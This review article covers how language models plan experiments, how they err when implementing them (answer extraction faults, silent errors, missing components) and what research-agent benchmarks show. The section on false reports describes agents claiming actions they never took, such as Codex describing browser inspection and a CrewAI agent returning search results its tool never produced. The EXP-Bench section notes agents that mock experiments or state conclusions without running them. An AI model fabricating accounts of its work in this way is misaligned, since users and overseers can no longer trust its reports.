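# Language models as assistants in experiment design: how well they plan and how well they catch their own implementation errors

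## What does it mean for a model to help design an experiment?

Designing an experiment means deciding what to compare, what to hold fixed, what to measure, and which results would count for or against the idea being tested. Researchers now give part of this work to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing and computer code that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

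At one end, a scientist asks a model only for a plan and then does the experiment without further help. At the other, the scientist supplies a question and lets the model plan the experiment, write and run the code, and write up the result. This second arrangement requires more than a language model, which by itself can only produce text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

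The harness is ordinary code around the model that works in a loop. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop step by step. The harness sends the model the task and the history so far, and the model returns either a final answer or an action, such as a command to run. The harness parses that output, carries out the action, adds the result to the history and repeats the loop until the task ends. This matters for experiments because the model learns about its own run only through that history. If a script prints only a final accuracy, the model sees only that number unless it opens the underlying files.

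### One experiment, stage by stage

Take a small experiment of a kind that agents can run from start to finish on a computer. The question is which of two prompts, A or B, gets more correct answers from a model on arithmetic word problems. (A prompt is the instruction text that the model receives.)

The experiment plan sets out the hypothesis, conditions, controls, measurements and analysis before anyone writes code. In this plan, the same model answers 400 questions under each prompt, drawn from the same pool and run with the same settings, so that only the prompt's wording differs. The outcome is accuracy, and a significance test is used to check whether any difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

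The next step is writing the code. Most of it is routine, such as sending the questions and storing the replies. But the model replies in sentences, so the code has to turn "that leaves 18 apples" into the number 18 before comparing it with the answer key. The code that does this is called the answer extractor. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) presents the full sequence as prompt, generated text, extractor, normalised answer, and score.

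Running the script in the harness produces a run record containing the code, logs, raw replies and scores. The analysis computes two accuracies and a test result from the scores, and the report turns these into a sentence about which prompt is better.

Benchmarks for research agents divide an experiment into nearly the same stages. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks built from 51 published AI papers and scores an agent's design, implementation, execution and conclusion separately. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, then traces each wrong or missing claim back to planning, implementation, execution or the forming of a conclusion. Separating the stages is useful because a wrong conclusion does not by itself show where the experiment failed. It can come from a bad plan or from an implementation error,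 meaning a fault that makes the code, data or run differ from what the plan requires. *FIRE-Bench* counts incorrect answer extraction among the implementation errors.

### A sound plan and a wrong finding

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70% with prompt A and 72% with prompt B. The extractor handles the way the model phrases its answers under A. Under B, one reply in five ends a little differently, perhaps with a unit or a closing remark, and the extractor misreads it and marks it wrong. If the misread replies are correct as often as the others, the script counts only 80% of B's correct answers. It then reports 70.0% for A and 57.6% (0.80 × 72%) for B.

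The gap of 12.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of a difference measures how much it would typically vary if one drew fresh questions. For two independent samples of 400, it is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400 + 0.576 × 0.424 / 400), or about 3.4 points. The gap is therefore about 3.7 standard errors, well above the two that researchers usually require. If the prompts were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 tries.

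| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 72.0% | B ahead by 2.0 points | 0.6 |
| Accuracy as scored | 70.0% | 57.6% | A ahead by 12.4 points | 3.7 |

The faulty extractor, not the plan, led the experiment to the false conclusion that A is clearly better. With a working extractor, the experiment would most likely have found no detectable difference, since a 2-point gap is well within the noise at this sample size.

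More data makes matters worse. With 1,600 questions per prompt the standard error halves, the false gap stays where it was, and the result now stands at more than seven standard errors. The test only asks whether the luck of the draw could explain the gap, and the extractor's mistake has nothing to do with the draw. One of the agent reports that Wang and colleagues reproduce, from runs made mostly in August 2025, calls a difference of 3.71 standard errors significant. By the usual rules that is correct, and the figure would look the same whether it came from a real effect or from a misreading. (A handful of replies with known answers, fed to the extractor beforehand, would tell the two apart.)

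If anything, the example is mild compared with a published case. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied whether a wrong hint in a conversation lowers a model's accuracy. In a side test on synthetic questions with a small model, their scoring code marked 154 of 400 replies correct without the hint and 0 of 400 with it, an apparent penalty of 38.5 points. When they read the replies, they found that every one scored as wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested. The parser had kept the marker as part of the answer. Once they deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, all 800 replies were scored as correct. The model had added the marker more often when the hint was present, so a difference in formatting looked exactly like the drop in accuracy they were studying.

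Verma measured how much the choice of scoring rule can change a result by scoring one set of replies with three rules, any of which a programmer might write without much thought. The replies came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answering 1,319 school-level word problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looks for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

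A misreading that affects every condition equally lowers all the scores and shrinks the gaps between them, which harms a comparison less than an uneven misreading does. Uneven misreadings seem to be common. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-based extraction understates accuracy by amounts that depend on the model's family and size and on the task. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traces some of the apparent weakness of models in French and German to an extractor that assumes English decimal points. Frontier models are affected too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning contest, better parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and left runs that were already clean unchanged, so a ranking based on the raw scores would have partly reflected formatting.

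### Crashes, silent errors and false reports

The extractor fault is harmful because the script runs to the end. If the extractor had crashed, that is, stopped with an error message at the first reply it could not read, the agent would have seen the message in its history and could have repaired the code at once. A silent error is an implementation error that lets the run finish and give a plausible but wrong result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) makes the same distinction for machine-learning software, separating exceptions, endless hangs and memory errors from wrong outputs and wrong gradients.

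Whether a failure causes a crash or a silent error can depend on how a programmer chose to handle unexpected input. Chen and colleagues examined 255 bug reports from four open-source agent projects, up to April 2026, in which a particular model response triggered the failure. In 49 of these, the model's output did not fit the format that the harness expected. The mismatch caused a crash 21 times and a silent error 19 times, depending largely on how strictly the harness parsed the output and what it did next. Across all 255 reports, silent errors were the largest group, with 108 cases against 71 crashes. Their true share is probably higher, since people can only report the silent errors they notice.

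Rerunning an experiment does little to guard against a silent error. An extractor that misreads one kind of reply will misread it on every run. The mistake may return even when an agent rewrites its code from scratch. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compares the wrong patches that coding agents produced over five runs of the same task and finds that patches from the same model were nearly identical. The agents had misread the task in the same way each time.

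A false report is a different kind of failure, because it describes work that never took place. In one case from Chen and colleagues, the coding agent Codex told a user that it had started the application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls. In another case, an agent built with the CrewAI framework returned what looked like web search results, although its search tool had never run. Chen and colleagues found 20 fabricated statements of this kind, 18 of which produced no visible sign of trouble.

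False reports and silent errors are easy to confuse because both leave a smooth, confident write-up, but they call for different remedies. Comparing the write-up with the run record exposes a false report, because the record has no matching entry. Kon and colleagues do a version of this in their benchmark, where a monitor checks the agent's logs for fake, hardcoded or placeholder data before scoring. The same comparison would find no problem in the extractor experiment, because the script did run and print 57.6%, and the report quotes that number accurately.

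### Monitoring and control

To catch the extractor fault by itself, an agent would need what psychologists call metacognition. They divide it into monitoring, which is judging whether one's own work is sound, and control, which is changing course when it is not. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers have applied the idea to language models, and warns that many papers use the term loosely, often for any step in which a model reviews and revises its output. The two-part meaning is the useful one for experiments. Faced with 57.6%, an agent would first have to suspect that something is wrong (monitoring), then put the analysis aside, open B's raw replies, repair the extractor and score everything again (control).

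An agent can notice a problem with its experiment and still not investigate it. Another of the reports in Wang and colleagues' study comes from an agent that tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. The agent's script parsed only 182 of 500 replies, or 36.4%. The agent reported this figure and listed it as a limitation, but still concluded that there was no racial difference. The 318 unparsed replies might not have changed that conclusion, but the agent didn't check.

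*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the link between monitoring (detecting one's own errors) and control (acting on them) in 20 models by asking each model, after every answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even though nearly all its answers were correct. Cacioli interprets keeping nearly every answer as monitoring without control. That may be right, but a model that could not detect its errors would also keep nearly every answer, and the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

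*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating whether a model can judge its chance of success from whether it acts on that judgment, because it measures each on its own. Nine models rated their chance of success before solving a problem and again afterwards. The ratings tracked accuracy fairly well, but the models did not consistently reason for longer on the problems they were unsure of. Cao and colleagues then built a harness that uses the ratings to decide when the model should try again, with a rule fitted on 100 separate problems. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 48.3% to 56.9% over 1,859 questions. Some of that gain surely comes from the extra attempts, 2.4 per question on average. But a method that always made four attempts and combined them reached only 53.7%, so knowing when to retry seems to have helped too.

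This fits the view of van Duijn and colleagues that the evidence for control in language models is thinner than the evidence for monitoring. It is less clear how far this carries over to experiments. The studies by Cacioli and by Cao and colleagues used separate questions with known answers, and models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. An experiment has many steps and no answer key. In the extractor example, a model could rightly report high confidence in the final calculation, because the arithmetic on the recorded scores is correct. It would have to doubt the scores themselves, and for that it would need to read some of B's replies.

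## How good are the experiments that models plan?

Much of the evidence that models plan experiments well comes from experts who rated proposals without knowing who wrote them. In a 2024 study at Stanford University, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected ideas on seven topics in natural language processing from 49 researchers and from an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to DeepLearning.AI's *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, each proposal included a step-by-step plan, a backup plan and examples of expected results, so the reviewers saw the outline of an experiment as well as an idea. On average, they rated the model's proposals as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work than the human ones.

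In that study the model chose the idea as well as the plan. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested planning alone by holding the idea fixed. For each of eight projects, an expert supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan from these, as did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four faculty members and senior postdocs scored all 32 plans blind, from 1 to 5. The models' plans averaged 3.51 and the human plans 3.52.

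Despite that near-tie, results varied widely between projects. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight. The models did best where the human plan was weak (in one gravitational-wave project it scored only 2.4) and lost to detailed plans by specialists. The format may also have helped the models, since faults are less likely to show in a methods section of under 300 words. The models' plans scored lowest on feasibility, at 3.24, but the human plans scored only slightly higher on it, at 3.31.

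Reviewers have rated more recent models less favourably. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reviewers 192 unlabelled documents, half of them proposals by six models and half papers that researchers published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation, 11 lower on soundness, 12 lower on feasibility and 20 lower on expected success.

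The comparison favours the humans, because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked. It was also only loosely blind. Reviewers guessed that a model had written the text in 86% of the reviews of model proposals and 39% of the reviews of papers. Several of the six models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rather than the strongest of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the highest-rated of the six, scored slightly higher than the papers on soundness (51.0 to 49.8) and clearly higher on presentation, but 9 points lower on expected success.

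### Choosing the experiments and choosing the materials

*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored each part of a plan separately, which shows where the plan is weak in a way that an overall rating doesn't. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given the task, related work and method from each of 300 machine-learning papers and asked for a full set of experiments. GPT-5.2 then compared each plan with the experiments in the original paper and gave up to 5 points for each of six parts.

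Three of the parts cover which experiments to run: the main test, the ablations (reruns with one component removed, to see what it contributes) and any further analyses. The other three cover the datasets, the metrics and the baselines (existing methods that a new one has to beat). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total, 18.6 out of 30, with 4.62 for further analyses and 2.01 for datasets. No model reached 3 points for datasets, baselines or metrics.

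The total scores deserve little trust because a model assigned them. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 also scored the plans, and both rated the model-written ones almost a full point above the human ones, but the human reviewers did not share that preference. The difference in scores between the two halves of a plan is more informative, though some of it may also come from the scoring. A proposal to vary the main settings and see what changes would suit almost any paper, while a proposed dataset either matches the one the paper used or doesn't, even if it would work just as well.

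With web search, GPT-5.2's total score fell from 18.2 to 16.8. It gained slightly on materials but lost more on the choice of experiments. Liu, Wu and colleagues then built a harness that makes the model choose datasets and baselines first, then plan the experiments in a separate stage. The harness raised GPT-5.2's total to 20.5, but the model still scored only 8.0 out of 15 on materials.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

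In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings given to ideas in the 2024 study predicted how good the completed projects would be. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen, without revealing its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the agent. The researchers had three months, and spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and producing a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind, with four or five reviews per project.

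The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after execution. The changes come from the unrounded scores.

| Measure | Human ideas: before | After | Change | Model ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
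| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more than those of the human ideas (the corrected p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce such a difference, run from 0.001 to 0.025). However, the human lead after execution is not significant on any measure when each idea is counted once. It becomes significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall score only if every review counts as a separate data point, and reviews of the same project are hardly independent. It is therefore safe to conclude that the model's ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

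The drop shows that the reviewers had overrated the model's plans on paper. Human researchers implemented the plans, so the drop doesn't measure how well models code. Careless implementation is unlikely to explain it, because the reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality (3.58 out of 5) and almost the same average for faithfulness to the original idea.

The fall in novelty is surprising, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Perhaps the model's proposals seemed newer in outline than they did once somebody had worked them out in full. Harsher reviewers can't be the whole reason, because the human ideas kept their novelty score.

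The reviewers' comments suggest some of what they had missed in the proposals. When they had only the proposal, many assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. When they had the finished paper, nearly all of them discussed the results, and they also pointed out missing baselines, missing ablations, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. Several of these faults could have been found in the proposal.

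Some of the plans also could not be carried out in full within three months. One of the model's ideas called for native speakers of several languages to rate the outputs, and a reviewer of the proposal said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out had a model rate the outputs instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the 24 model ideas and in none of the human ones. Leaving those six out does not change the main result.

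The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, but they altered the metrics more often for the model ideas (13 times across 24 ideas) than for the human ones (five times across 19). This difference fits the weakness in materials that Liu, Wu and colleagues found in later models. Because of all these changes, the scores after execution are for plans that a human had already partly repaired.

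Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and the ideas were all about new ways of prompting, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current models or other fields. The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* also doubted that newer models' proposals would work, but they were again only predicting the outcome. The difficulty of judging an idea from its text seems likely to last. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) paired 26 research ideas that their authors had carried out with rewrites that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the final texts preferred the untested rewrite in ten of the 26 pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this.

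### Do models use results to choose the next experiment?

The plans discussed so far were single documents, but many experiments run in rounds, and the results of one round should shape the next. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested an agent on this kind of experiment. The agent had five rounds to find genes that change a cell's behaviour when switched off in a laboratory, such as how much of an immune signal the cell produces. In each round it chose 128 genes from more than 18,000, and the researchers added the outcomes from existing data to its prompt. A gene counted as a hit if its effect was strong enough.

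As a negative control, they then repeated the search with the outcomes shuffled, so that each gene the agent tried came back with another gene's result. An agent that learns from its results should do worse with shuffled ones. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found 265 hits across five datasets with true results and 270 with shuffled results. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, showed no consistent benefit from true results either.

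Classical methods did better on most of the datasets. The simplest, Linear UCB, represents each gene as a list of numbers, fits a linear formula that predicts the outcome from those numbers, and updates the formula after every round. It then scores each gene by its predicted outcome plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the genes with the highest scores. The bonus makes it explore uncertain genes instead of choosing only those that already look good.

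| Method of choosing genes | Hits, summed over five datasets |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 152 |
| Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | 265 |
| Same agent, shuffled results | 270 |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and a gene-similarity tool | 293 |
| Linear UCB | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 names a few genes, a simple rule adds similar ones | 454 |

The table shows that the models help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found far more hits than random choice, presumably because it had read about the genes in training. The best total came from a hybrid in which Claude Sonnet 4 named five genes per round and a fixed rule filled the batch with their nearest untested neighbours. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the model's five genes with random ones, the total fell from 454 to 240. In a second task, finding molecules with a given property, Linear UCB beat this hybrid on two of three datasets, perhaps because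 there are too many possible molecules for a model to have read about each one.

These models brought useful knowledge to the first round but apparently learned little from later rounds. This looks like a failure of control, in the previous section's terms, because the evidence was in the prompt but did not change the agent's choices. However, the shuffling test covered only three models, all from 2024, and did not include Claude Sonnet 4. A long list of gene names and measurements is also hard to learn from. An agent may well ignore a faint pattern across hundreds of numbers but still respond to an error message.

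### A narrower range of ideas

Even if each plan is sensible, a model that keeps proposing the same kind of study will leave other kinds undone. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared collections of ideas. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works behind it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then proposed a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those earlier works. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted every idea by the kind of research gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed, with seven categories for each.

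Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Chen, Zhao and Cohan measure how evenly ideas are spread across the categories using normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even spread and 0 when all the ideas fall into one category. For the kinds of gap, the entropy was 0.93 for the human papers and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models.

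The prompt probably accounts for some of this, because it included an instruction to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages ideas that combine them. The human authors had no such instruction. The number of sources also matters, since the human ideas came from thousands of teams and each model's ideas came from a single source. The models' individual ideas could still be specific. On a rating of how precisely an idea identifies the obstacle it addresses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 and the human papers scored 2.56.

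*IdeaTaste* measured the same distance by checking how many of the ideas in 2026 papers also appeared in proposals that models wrote from earlier literature. The proposals overlapped with the human papers about 18% as much as those papers overlapped with one another. They matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their methods and research plans. This is partly to be expected, since two human teams with the same problem rarely choose the same method either. The reviewers gave proposals that resembled no published paper 47 out of 100 for expected success, against 54 for those with a human counterpart, so they mostly did not see the unmatched proposals as overlooked opportunities.

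### What a reader can judge before anything runs

A good experiment plan needs a test that could refute the hypothesis, a fair baseline, and resources the researcher can obtain. A careful reader can check much of this in advance.

The test is the easiest part of a plan to check on paper, because the reader can go through the possible results and ask what each would mean. In the comparison of prompts A and B from the previous section, 400 questions per prompt were too few to detect the true 2-point gap reliably. An 80% chance of detecting it requires a standard error of about 0.7 points, which takes roughly 8,000 questions per prompt. A reader can calculate this before the experiment is run, and see that the plan with 400 questions can't refute the hypothesis that B is slightly better.

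A plan shows whether the new method will be compared with a strong baseline on the same data and with the same settings, but not whether whoever runs the experiment will set up that baseline with equal care. Readers can mostly judge resources by counting hours, computing costs and people, though they can easily miss a problem when the proposal is attractive, as with the native speakers in the Stanford study. No reader can tell from the plan whether the idea will work, and this is where the model's ideas lost the most.

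Experts often disagree about which proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers' preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their differences in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgments they felt strongly about. Some of the disagreements had come from misreading the text. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, on which they estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice in 60% of those pairs.

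Model judges did somewhat better in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Ideation Arena* (2026), where 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between ideas from different models. The best of 14 model judges agreed with the scientists on overall quality 72.6% of the time. The judges had particular trouble assessing feasibility, which matters because human reviewers keep finding that model-written plans are weak in this respect.

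In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models a narrower question, whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the conference reviewers' scores. Twelve models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals. The reviewers had seen the results, so some of the faults may not have been visible in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had twelve researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

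Telling the models to be strict mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections. They approved only 19.9% of the proposals that were unsound by the conference labels, but they recognised just 36.2% of the sound ones, down from 91.8%. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal it saw. Claude Opus 4.6 did best under the strict instructions, rejecting 72.2% of the unsound proposals and approving 66.4% of the sound ones.

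## What goes wrong when models turn a plan into code?

A plan can satisfy reviewers and still leave hundreds of small decisions to whoever writes the code. EXP-Bench, by Kon and colleagues, scores the stages of an experiment separately. It gives an agent a research question, an outline of the method, and a published paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent then has up to 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and state a conclusion.

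The model o3-mini grades the design and implementation by the share of required items each contains, and judges whether the conclusion is correct. A separate program tests whether the code runs in a fresh copy of the environment. The table gives average scores, in percent, for five models in OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents.

| Model | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | All four fully correct |
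|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are little guide to how often a current agent would fail. The drop in the last column comes partly from multiplying the success rates of the stages. An agent that got each of four independent stages right half the time would get all four right in one task out of 16. The last column also gives no partial credit, so code with nine of its ten required parts gets 90% for implementation and nothing for the experiment as a whole.

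Kon and colleagues measured how the average score fell as they added requirements, using only the tasks whose code they ran. The score was 20.6% when they checked only for cheating and fake data. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when they added implementation, and to 0.2% when they added execution.

Scoring the stages together also removes unearned credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code ran in 33.2% of the tasks checked, but it both ran and implemented the right experiment in only 14.9%. For Amazon Nova Pro, the figures were 26.8% and zero. Code that only mocks an experiment can still run. An agent can also reach a correct conclusion without evidence, and agents in OpenHands often gave a plausible answer without running the experiment.

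A design earns marks here only by matching the variables, constants and steps of the original paper, so even a sensible alternative loses marks. This may explain why the design scores are low even though reviewers rated models' plans about as highly as human ones.

The most common implementation fault by far was a missing component (39.7%). The most common execution fault was missing or misconfigured software (29.4%), followed by broken scripts and missing files (23.8%). The percentages for all the stages add up to more than 100, so they are useful only for ranking faults within a stage. Implementation faults can also be harder to notice than execution faults. A missing software library usually stops the run. But some agents left out label smoothing and Mixup, two techniques that alter the training examples to make a model more robust. Training works without them, so the script reports a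 score for a different method from the one in the plan.

### Removing one function, then two

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) left agents far less to decide. They took the code of four papers that other researchers had already replicated and deleted the contents of selected functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). The agent received the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. To pass, it had to rewrite the missing functions and report every result to within 5% of the original code's.

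The last column of the table shows the expected pass rate for two functions if each passed independently at the one-function rate.

| Model | One function removed | Two removed | Expected for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

When the number of missing functions rose from one to two, pass rates fell mostly as expected from multiplying the chances of getting each function right, but every model did somewhat worse than that. One reason may be that the tasks with two missing functions also had more results to reproduce, an average of 8.7 compared with 6.1. With five functions removed, most models passed almost no tasks.

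The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. They could then read the error message and try again, which led to working code in 29.1% of runs but correct code in only 18.6%. If the correct runs are a subset of the recovered ones, as they appear to be, more than a third of the repaired programs ran to the end but gave wrong numbers. The agents had no published results to compare those numbers with.

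The agents also made surprisingly little use of the description of the experiment. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it. Kim and colleagues found that the surrounding code often showed what the function had to do, and that agents tended to imitate that code rather than follow the paper. This works while most of the original code remains, but with four functions missing, the agent without the paper failed every task.

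Models could often produce a correct version if given several attempts. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% to 48.2% when it made five attempts and the best one was chosen using an answer key. When GPT-4o chose the best attempt itself, its pass rate rose by less.

### Where do the errors begin?

*AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) concludes from scores like these that implementation is the main obstacle for systems that do research on their own. It argues that models can already produce novel ideas but cannot reliably do the work needed to test them.

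Some of their evidence comes from PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 earned 43.4% of the marks for writing the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% of the marks for running it and 0.7% for matching the published results. (The introduction mistakenly gives 1.8% as Claude's overall PaperBench score.) The figures come from two different models, so they don't measure how much one agent's score drops between writing code and running it.

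Zhu and colleagues also had a reviewing model assess 28 papers written by five automated research systems. It found experimental weaknesses in all 28, but that category includes design and analysis as well as code. It also raised doubts about the novelty of 25 papers, which is some evidence against the claim that ideas are the systems' strength.

The results of FIRE-Bench seem to suggest the opposite. The agent receives a research question and the datasets and models to use, but no method, and has to rediscover a published finding. In runs made mainly in August 2025, the best of four agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of the agent's claims that were right with the share of the published findings it recovered. On the benchmark's website, as of March 2026, Wang and colleagues divide the agents' errors as follows.

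| Stage | Typical errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Using a different method, or answering a different question | 73.6% |
| Implementation | Unsound code or missing steps | 3.0% |
| Execution | Stopping before the run, endless loops, runtime errors | 5.6% |
| Analysis | Misreading the results or generalising too far | 17.8% |

The 3.0% is best read as a minimum for faulty code. For each error, a model read the agent's log alongside the original paper and proposed the stage where the error first arose, and Wang and colleagues then checked the proposal. So if an agent chose the wrong method and also coded it badly, the error counts as a planning error. Using any method other than the original paper's can also count as a planning error, although the agents' wrong claims were rarely plausible alternatives to the published findings.

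The kinds of failure also depend on the tasks. The 30 main tasks are about the behaviour of language models and need no large-scale training, so much of the code only has to send prompts and score replies. On ten further tasks about computer vision and the workings of neural networks, more of the failures came from implementation and execution.

### How code goes wrong without crashing

None of these counts says much about how common silent errors are, but the mechanisms are easier to describe.

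Missing normalisation is among the simplest errors. Normalising data means putting it into a common form before comparing it or training on it. In EXP-Bench, some agents left RevIN out of forecasting experiments. This step rescales each series of measurements before it enters the model and reverses the rescaling afterwards. A forecasting model can train without RevIN, but its larger errors then look like a weakness of the method under test. Text also needs normalising. One FIRE-Bench agent converted answers to lower case and removed punctuation and articles before comparing them with the key. Without that step, "The Beatles." would be marked wrong if the key has "beatles".

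The fault in the example of prompts A and B was wrong answer extraction. Wang and colleagues list an extreme form of this error, in which the code never extracts the final answer and so reports zero accuracy on every dataset. That result is easy to notice, but another of the agent reports they reproduce may contain a subtler case. The agent tested whether models improve their answers by reviewing them. On 30 school-level maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63% to 93% after one review and 97% after two, and the agent concluded that self-correction strongly improves a stronger model's maths. The published study had found that models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

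GPT-4o's first-attempt score of 63% is suspicious because GPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 83% on its first attempt in the same experiment. Perhaps GPT-4o's first replies often lacked the "Final Answer:" line that the agent's script required, and the review added it. With only 30 problems, chance could also have contributed. Reading the 11 replies that the script marked wrong would probably settle the question.

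Leaked test data has the opposite effect, because it usually makes results look too good. A model should be tested on examples that had no influence on its training. Suppose a script removes duplicates only after splitting the data into training and test sets. Copies of some test examples may then remain in the training set, and the model can score well on them by memory. Nothing crashes, and a high score gives nobody a reason to look for a fault. (Programs can detect some kinds of leakage automatically.)

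Models may also have read, in training, the papers that benchmarks for research agents are based on. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no consistent advantage for the earlier ones. GPT-5 in OpenHands, for example, scored higher on the later papers for hard tasks (31.0 versus 22.6) but higher on the earlier papers for medium tasks (44.5 versus 23.1). Most of the groups had fewer than ten tasks, too few to rule out a modest effect.

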